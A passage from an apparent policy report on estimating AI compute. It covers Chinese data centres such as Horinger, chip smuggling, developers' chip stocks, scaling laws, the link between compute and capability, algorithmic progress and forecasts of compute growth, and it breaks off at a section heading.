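The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

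Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists by date the satellite evidence of which buildings were running. In some images, coloured smears on the cooling fans show that they were turning when the satellite passed. Others show water vapour above the towers or cars parked outside. By 18 August 2026, three buildings showed such signs, and Epoch AI expects the fourth to start running in December.

Because a running building may still be partly empty, the analysts multiplied the 286 megawatts by the reported occupancy rate for the district's server racks, about 76%, to get about 217 megawatts. The three operating buildings account for 170 of these.

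No image shows the chips, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contained the mix of chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. The estimated total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

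The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom, which is wide for a site that analysts have studied so closely. The main comparison still holds, because even the highest figure for Horinger is only about an eighth of the roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Colossus 2 had in August 2026. Horinger's 170 megawatts are 18% of Colossus 2's 946, but its computing power is only 7%, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Judging a country's AI capacity by its power stations therefore requires knowing which chips they supply.

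Cottier and Bye also searched the main Chinese hubs and reviewed the leading candidates. They found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is fairly good evidence that China had no data centre close in size to the largest American one, but weaker evidence about the national total, which may be spread over many smaller sites.

Official Chinese figures provide only a loose check on the Horinger estimate. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) gives Inner Mongolia's computing capacity as 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, or 3.63 × 10^20 operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, the whole region had about 183,000 H100-equivalents and Horinger had 44% of them. If they are 16-bit operations, the regional total doubles and Horinger's share falls to 22%. Both results are believable, so the official figure is consistent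 with the estimate but cannot confirm it.

Smuggled chips add more to the uncertainty about how much compute China has than any single site does. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered the country in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

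Customs data are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The data don't show which chips the servers contained.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and a survey of Chinese territory would miss these. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that is right, a government that added up China's legal purchases and domestic production would count only a little over half of the total.

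### How much five developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the compute available to five American developers for research, training and inference. The figures below are for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
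| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company filings and satellite images |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over time, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The model also includes a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures cover whole buildings, including cooling, in which case there would be fewer chips.

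OpenAI's computing capacity can also be estimated from its spending. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. This agrees with the estimate based on power, which is reassuring because the two methods use different data. They agreed less well for the end of 2024, when spending implied 506,000 H100-equivalents and power implied 384,000.

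The estimate for Google DeepMind multiplies three numbers. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were running, and DeepMind may have had the use of 46% of those:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million.

The last factor could be between 32% and 67%. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but some of that half runs DeepMind's models for corporate customers, and some of the other half runs search and advertising. Epoch AI describes part of this estimate as guesswork. Meta's figure has the same weakness because the company uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

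For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI has reasons to distort this number, which does not fit well with reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. But a single Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is credible.

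SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX described its data centres in the documents for its share offering. Even so, Epoch AI gives a median of 615,000 in its announcement and 635,000 in its current documentation.

OpenAI's 1.74 million was 11% of the world's operating compute if the total was 16 million, and 14.5% if it was 12 million. Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% at the end of 2025 is based on this range. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, and the five developers together probably used less than half of the world total. The rest presumably went to smaller developers, openly released models, image and video generation, recommendation systems and scientific work. Even accurate figures for world chip sales are therefore a poor guide to how much compute any leading developer has.

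The estimates also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. A regulator who relied on the December table a year later would have badly outdated figures for Anthropic and would credit SpaceXAI with chips that it now rents to a competitor.

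### From a stock of chips to a training run

A developer's stock limits what it can train, and the hardware formula shows by how much. Suppose that OpenAI had put a quarter of its December 2025 stock, about 436,000 H100-equivalents, into one training run for 100 days at 40% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, the run would perform

436,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8,640,000 s ≈ 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Across the 90% range for the stock, the result ranges from 1.1 × 10^27 to 1.9 × 10^27. The number format has a larger effect. Epoch AI believes most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which would double the central result to 3.0 × 10^27.

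Either result exceeds the estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 operations for GPT-6 Astra, the largest run in Epoch AI's database. OpenAI probably had enough hardware at the end of 2025 to train a larger model than any in the database, but, as with the similar calculation for Anthropic's Mythos model, this does not show that it did. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users, and much of the rest went to experiments. The chips were also spread across data centres belonging to several cloud companies, and a single training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly. The same 436,000 chips could instead have carried out fifteen runs of 10^26 operations each, and outsiders could not tell the difference from the total.

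The chip stock is more useful for setting an upper limit on training compute. If OpenAI had run every chip it had in December 2025 at full rated speed for a year, using 8-bit numbers and serving no customers, it would have performed about 1.1 × 10^29 operations. No model trained on that stock within a year could have used more. A realistic limit is far lower, but this one can be calculated from a sound estimate of how many chips OpenAI has, without guessing how it divides them among uses.

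A large lead in hardware gives a country more experiments, more runs and more users, but it does not by itself prevent a rival from training one very large model. On the same assumptions of 40% utilisation and 100 days, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform 5.5 × 10^26 operations with 8-bit numbers, or half that with 16-bit numbers. The higher figure is slightly more than Grok 4's training took. Huawei might not reach 40% utilisation on a run of that size, and the run would occupy the whole site. Still, Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity and could come close to repeating what was recently the largest known training run.

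### What governments receive

Governments already hold much of the data for these estimates. Customs services record shipments of servers, securities regulators receive company accounts, local authorities issue permits for generators and buildings, and prosecutors collect evidence of smuggling. But these offices collect the data for other purposes, so an organisation like Epoch AI has to combine it.

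Notices from developers are a more direct source. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes the AI Act's compute threshold. The notice concerns that model, and the Act does not require an inventory of the developer's chips. Officials must protect trade secrets in the information they receive, so the public cannot use the notices to check outside estimates. The Act also exempts AI systems used solely for military purposes.

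The revoked US order of 2023 went further in requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, which would have given the federal government something close to a register of the biggest sites. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has depended on voluntary cooperation, so it learns only what developers choose to share about their compute.

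None of this shows a government what a foreign company is doing with rented American chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers, as banks are. The newsletter's writers also hope that Washington secretly keeps a credible estimate. It is not publicly known whether the American, British or European authorities have classified counts of the world's AI chips.

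Even with better reporting, three things would remain uncertain: the split between training and inference, which a company can change within days; the number of chips that have left the legal market; and military use. Military data centres need chips from the same few factories as everyone else, so their hardware should appear in production totals, but sales records and developers' notices might not identify the sites. Production totals can therefore put an upper limit on estimates of how much compute a state might be hiding, but they can't show whether it is hiding any.

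### The price of closer tracking

Cloud companies could fill several of these gaps, but their customers would lose some confidentiality. A detailed usage log would show when a developer began a large run, how long it lasted and perhaps that it had failed and started again. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would value that information, so a government that collected such logs in one place would have to guard them well. Customers with no connection to advanced AI, such as hospitals or newspapers, also have good reasons not to want officials to know what they compute.

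Yearly totals seem much less sensitive. OpenAI published its own power capacity for three years running and circulated an estimate of Anthropic's. Investors already learn a good deal about publicly traded companies. Requiring each large developer to report its stock of chips, and how it divides them between research and serving customers, would reveal little that competitors do not already try to estimate. It would also replace the weakest guesses in the table above.

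Identity checks need not cover many people. A run of 10^26 operations over 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. A rule that applied only to customers renting several thousand chips at once would not affect most cloud users. Large developers rent from several companies, so someone would have to combine the records, but that requires only names, chip counts and dates. The detailed logs could stay with the cloud companies unless a developer's reported total did not match its bills.

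## Estimating capability from training compute

Once a government has a figure for a model's training compute, it can then estimate what the model can do. Compute predicts a model's average error quite well but its test scores less well. It has also become a weaker predictor of test scores since developers began training models to reason.

### Scaling laws

Researchers find a scaling law by training a series of models of different sizes and plotting each one's loss against its training compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that loss follows a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues separated the effects of model size and data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give their formula, which in simpler notation is

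L = F + a/N^α + b/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. F is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, since nothing can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results.

More training compute brings steady but small gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the removable part of the loss, L − F, shrinks in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts it by about 19% (10^−0.093 ≈ 0.81). Hoffmann's team had measured an exponent of −0.154, which implies a cut of 30%, but they used different text and split it into tokens differently. A scaling law fitted to one developer's models may therefore be somewhat wrong for another's.

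Loss also depends on how a developer divides compute between model size and data, so two models trained with equal compute can have different losses. Kaplan's team advised using most of any increase in compute for larger models, but Hoffmann's team later found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the inefficiency from following Kaplan's advice grows with scale, but stays below a factor of ten over much of the range of compute that developers now use.

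### From error to ability

Loss is an average over a very large body of text, most of which has nothing to do with any particular skill, so a model could learn a good deal of chemistry with little effect on the average. Even when a skill improves steadily, success at a task that depends on it may not. If a task takes ten steps and a single mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about 11% of the time (0.8^10). The success rate rises to 35% at 90% accuracy per step, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. Anyone who tested only the whole task would see almost no success for several generations of models and then a rapid increase.

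The choice of test can have a similar effect. For each of many benchmarks, Epoch AI has fitted an S-shaped curve that relates a model's score to its general capability. Some curves are steep, so a slightly better model scores much higher. All of them are flat near 0% and 100%, where models of quite different ability get almost the same score.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 versions of language models released between 2022 and 2026. Among models that had only gone through pre-training, those with more compute frequently scored lower than those with less. The best scores after post-training followed compute much more consistently. They therefore estimated a ceiling for each amount of pre-training compute, defined as the score that 98% of models stay below. At 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling was 83%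 on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on a set of difficult science questions.

To test whether the ceilings last, the researchers fitted them to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A ceiling that ignored compute also came fairly close, which makes this result less impressive. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the ceiling that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the ceiling based on compute.

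Mathematics was the main exception. Over the period, the ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from about 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics test, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Better training can apparently give a small model a lot of mathematical skill, while broad knowledge still requires a larger one. Training compute is therefore a better guide to what a model knows than to how well it reasons.

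### Compute and scores in 809 models

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure how much of the difference between models is due to compute. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, adjusted the scores for random guessing, and calculated each model's training compute with the usual formula for parameters and tokens. They then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε.

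The left side is the log-odds of the model's score, y. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. This scale suits test scores because a model near 100% has little room left to improve. On the right, β₀ is a constant and β is the amount that a tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends on the developer and captures what Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", such as better data or engineering. The term ε is whatever the other terms don't explain.

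Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models, and 45% across the 122 models from major developers. The developer explained 14% to 18%, and shared progress explained less. The largest part of the variation in the full sample, 47%, was in ε, the differences between individual models that compute, date and developer did not explain.

Yet Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Both figures can be true because they describe different comparisons. The 32% concerns differences among models of every size, many of which share a base model. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models descended from 211 base models. Variants of one base model have almost the same training compute, so compute cannot explain why one variant scores higher than another.

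The frontier figure of 80% to 90% comes from two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, each the best in the data for its period. For each model, Mertens and colleagues calculated compute's share of the sum of the equation's terms, which was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. By their count, GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times as much compute, which outweighs even large differences in efficiency. The 80% to 90% figure does not measure how accurately compute predicts a leading model's score.

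The study's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, 10^27.6 FLOP, is also probably too high. It relies on a website's estimates of the model's size and data, and is more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the largest run in Epoch's database. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Llama 2 70B is a questionable starting point too, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, with some 25 times the compute, in March 2023. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute the study assumes, the gain since Llama 2 that the equation attributes to compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1 in log-odds. The total gain was 2.5, so compute would still be the main cause.

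Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute they had taken from that website, and compute was again the largest contributor. The best late model in this version is DeepSeek-V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure is about 18 times too high because it counts all of the model's parameters instead of only those used for each token. With the correct figure and the same value of β, compute's contribution to the gain since Llama 2 would drop from 1.5 to about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. The claim that compute dominates at the frontier therefore rests on uncertain compute figures for very few models, though it may well be right for this period.

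The data also end in March 2025. They leave out ten reasoning models because nobody had figures for the compute those models use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten back, compute remained the largest driver of frontier progress but mattered less. The leading models of late 2026 are reasoning models, so the study describes a kind of model that is no longer at the frontier.

### A worked prediction

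The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and ten times the compute would raise them to 2.2 to 1, a score of 69%. The same increase in compute would take a model from 10% to about 20%, or from 90% to about 95%.

This is an average, and β seems to be lower for the models that matter most here. Mertens and colleagues found a β of 0.47 for the larger models from major developers, which would take the 50% model to just 61%. For the smaller models from the same companies, β was 1.10. They found no clear sign that β had changed over time, so the difference more likely comes from scale, or from the small samples of 61 models each.

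Individual models also stray a long way from the average. Within one developer and one period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much out of its compute as a model at the 10th percentile would have got from 41 times as much. On the log-odds scale that gap is

0.79 × log₁₀(41) ≈ 1.27.

If a typical model with a given amount of compute scores 50%, and the spread is symmetric, a model at the 10th percentile scores about 35% and one at the 90th about 65%. One model in five would fall outside that range. For hard mathematics, the spread in efficiency was 186-fold.

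Capability estimates are even less certain when the developer is unknown. The study rates Microsoft's models as about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's as 2.3 times. Some of this apparent efficiency may come from compute that the formula leaves out, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data for Microsoft's phi models.

### Effective compute

Because methods improve, the same count means more in a later year. Researchers allow for this by estimating effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines as

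effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If developers now need only a fifth as much compute as before to reach a given capability, a training run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the older standard. Such gains are usually called algorithmic progress, though better data also contribute.

In the equation above, the gain shared by all developers is 10^(δ/β). For the last of the three periods, δ was 0.69, which gives 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A model from late 2024 could therefore match one from early 2023 with about 7.5 times less compute. That averages roughly 3.5-fold a year, but the regression gives almost the same δ for the middle period as for the last, so nearly all the gain came between the first and middle periods.

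The result is also sensitive to β. For the larger models from major developers, δ was 0.80 and β was 0.47, and the same formula gives a gain of about 51-fold. When compute appears to have less effect, the calculation attributes more of the observed improvement to better methods, which is a weakness of every estimate of this type.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get a longer record by combining many tests. A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models reach the top of it. They assumed that

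score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The slope and difficulty belong to the benchmark, and the capability belongs to the model. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they found the values that fitted best. Two models that had never taken the same test could then be compared through the tests each had taken. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with newer data, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores mean anything.

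Capability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b.

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168, so multiplying compute by ten adds about 0.39 to the paper's original capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the leading ones. Developers therefore needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, less compute each year to reach the same capability.

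However, the estimated annual gain varied widely depending on which of the three Llama generations k came from. It was four- or fivefold with k from the first two and twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and gave an overall range of 1 to 50, where 1 means that methods did not improve at all.

### Gains that depend on scale

Effective compute treats a better method as a multiplier on training compute that is the same for everyone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that better methods and more compute are interchangeable only if the gain from a method does not vary with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without various improvements. Most improvements helped by less than a factor of two, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate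 gains.

Replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with the Transformer design that language models now use saved proportionally more compute in larger runs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. Extended to runs of about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the same curves imply a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs from all the improvements studied. The Transformer and the better balance between model size and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both give larger gains in larger runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might have been only twentyfold.

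The measured rate of progress then depends on the model chosen as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models that all use the same methods, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, they have a constant twofold advantage, so the growth rate is zero. A government using the LSTM baseline could therefore measure years of "algorithmic progress" even if nobody had invented a new method.

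The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 3,360-fold figure comes from extending the curves by about five powers of ten. The study also did not experiment with training data, which may be the bigger source of gains. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that trained small models with every combination of published methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. But those runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, and careful data selection may matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from almost everything.

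At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A commenter on the forum version objects that a few wasteful models drive the result, notably Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for weaker methods with a lot of compute. Such models are easy to match with less. The commenter grants that the compute needed to match them really does fall, but this differs from progress in the best methods.

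| Comparison | Fall in compute needed, per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2019 and 2025, small training runs | 1.57× | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| LSTMs and later designs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Leading models on 38 benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) | Ho and colleagues |
| All training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×), a best guess | Epoch AI |
| Least compute to match each existing level | 60× | MIRI |

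Many published estimates find that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which it halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates with nearly equal rates do not confirm one another, because two concern the compute for training and the third concerns the compute for running a model. For a regulator, the safest conclusion is that a training compute figure from two years ago needs adjusting by a factor of at least a few, and perhaps a hundred, before it is compared with a new one.

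### Reasoning training

Post-training has weakened the link between compute and capability more than any change in pre-training has. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compare GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. The reasoning training took little compute, and they judge that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference.

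On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1-high scores 2.28. If k is 0.168, achieving that gain through compute alone would have required about 21 times as much compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning techniques reduce the pre-training compute needed by a factor of ten. Both estimates are imprecise, and the benefit varies by subject because reasoning training teaches the skills that mathematics and science benchmarks test.

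DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example than o1, because OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 started from. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training. A regulator who saw only the total compute would have recorded that compute rising by about 20%.

The same thing happened across a whole product line. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base model, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of improvement. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pre-training run, came out during that time, and many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Ho and colleagues score it 2.09, well below GPT-5's 2.65, although GPT-5's final training run used less compute.

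Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Training compute cannot easily explain the acceleration. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

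This effect may be temporary. Reasoning training used little compute at first because developers had barely started on it. As it takes up a larger share of their compute, further gains will require more compute, and total training compute could again become a better guide to capability. No public data yet show whether that has happened.

### Thinking time and tools

A trained model's performance can also depend on how much compute it uses to answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's results on a composite index of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Astra scores 43 at its lowest reasoning setting, 52 at medium and 57 at the highest, with the same parameters and training compute each time. A regulator would record these as one model, despite the 14-point gap between the lowest and highest settings.

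Counting the compute used for answers would not be enough to estimate capability accurately, because models differ in how well they use it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 57, but produced about 78,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra. This comparison is rough because tokens from different models may not take equal compute.

Tools raise performance without any further training. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers note that OpenAI's o3 does much better on tests when it can use tools. They also cite Claude Code, a product in which Anthropic connects its models to external tools and databases, making them far more capable at programming. A company or its customers can add such tools after a model's release, and the regulator's count of training compute would stay the same.

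### What one model's count supports

A regulator that knows only how much compute a model was trained with, and when, can say roughly how the model compares with others of its time. The larger the gap in compute between two models, the more confident the regulator can be about which is more capable. If efficiency follows a bell curve with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues measured, then of two models from the same developer and period, the one with twice the compute would score higher about 63% of the time. With ten times the compute it would score higher 87% of the time, and with a hundred times, 99%. These odds apply to models without reasoning training, and they would be worse for models from different companies.

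Training compute can also suggest an upper limit on capability. Zhang and colleagues estimated ceilings that show what the best developers have so far achieved with a given amount of pre-training, and these ceilings have moved slowly on knowledge-heavy tests. For a regulator concerned with danger, the ceiling is more useful than the average because it allows for an unusually good developer. But the ceiling is defined so that about 2% of models exceed it, and most of the data come from openly released models. A company that has better private methods or distils a larger model could go well beyond it.

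A model's training compute does not support conclusions about a particular ability. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked GPT-6 Astra, the model with the largest known training run, first on the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. Anthropic has not disclosed Fable's training compute, but no figure for it could have predicted both results, because a single number can put two models in only one order. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues reduced the scores on their six benchmarks to a few underlying factors, only the main factor rose clearly with compute. A regulator who needs to know whether a model can find flaws in software or help with dangerous biology has to test for that ability.

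A low compute figure also doesn't show that a model is weak. The model could be small and trained with ordinary methods, distilled from a powerful teacher, or given very effective reasoning training. To tell these cases apart, the regulator would need separate compute figures for pre-training, post-training and teacher models, along with the release date and the results of the developer's earlier models. It could then narrow its estimate of the model's capability considerably. The earlier results are probably the most helpful, since they show how much capability the developer usually gets from its compute.

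Once good test results exist, the compute count adds little to what a regulator knows about that model's abilities. Before then, any estimate based on the count should be a range. In the MMLU-Pro example, if a developer's typical model scored 50% and its next one had ten times the compute, the central prediction would be 69%, with a four-in-five chance of a score between about 54% and 81%. If the developer also planned a new kind of reasoning training, the data could not be used to estimate how far above that range the model might score.

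## Forecasting future systems from compute growth

A developer can change its training methods within days, but it has to order chips, power and buildings years before it trains a model on them. A government that follows those orders can estimate fairly reliably how much compute developers will have in two years. It can then estimate what that compute would let their models do. This second estimate is less certain because it depends on how much progress comes from more compute and how much from better research, and AI models now do a growing share of the research.

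### Construction as advance notice

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the time needed to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. The largest known site, Colossus 2, had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by then, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If Meta used all of Hyperion for one 100-day run at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the run would perform

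3.7 × 10^6 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8,640,000 s ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP,

about 14 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The calculation requires no knowledge of Meta's methods or plans. It also says little about what Meta will actually train, since the company may divide the site among many uses or finish it late.

Construction data can also show changes in the pace of growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Two more doublings would take the record to about 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, well above the figure for Hyperion. Unless somebody finishes a site larger than Hyperion by then, growth in single-site capacity will have slowed, and a government could know this more than a year in advance.

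Developers' plans suggest the same. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its power capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in 2024 and 2025.

### Growth and its limits

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest training runs in two years would use 25 times as much compute as today's, or 16 to 36 times across the range. Most of the growth comes from spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and the chip performance a dollar buys rises 1.49-fold, which together give compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year.

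The recent part of this trend is based on little data, because few developers have disclosed their training compute since early 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than twice its estimate for Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. Fivefold annual growth would have made it about 6.5 times as large, so either growth has slowed or the largest training runs are secret.

Longer training runs supplied part of the past growth, and they are approaching an economic limit. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A developer that wants a finished model by a given date can start early with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones. If chips and methods together improve at a steady rate g, the value of a run of length L that ends on that date is proportional to

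L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better methods make training three times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much for the same money. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40 a year, so the best length is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months.

On current trends, developers will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, annual compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. Faster research would lower the limit on run length. If methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the best run would last less than five months.

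Developers cannot keep adding chips faster than the industry makes them. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, so it was taking a rising share of the world's supply. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80%, and after that their compute could grow little faster than the total.

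To keep up fourfold growth from there, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy. Revenue can pay for some of the growth. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But few forecasters would extend an eightfold rate for long. Compute growth seems more likely than not to slow towards the end of the decade, though the slowdown need not be abrupt, because even flat spending adds chips to the stock each year.

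### From compute growth to time horizons

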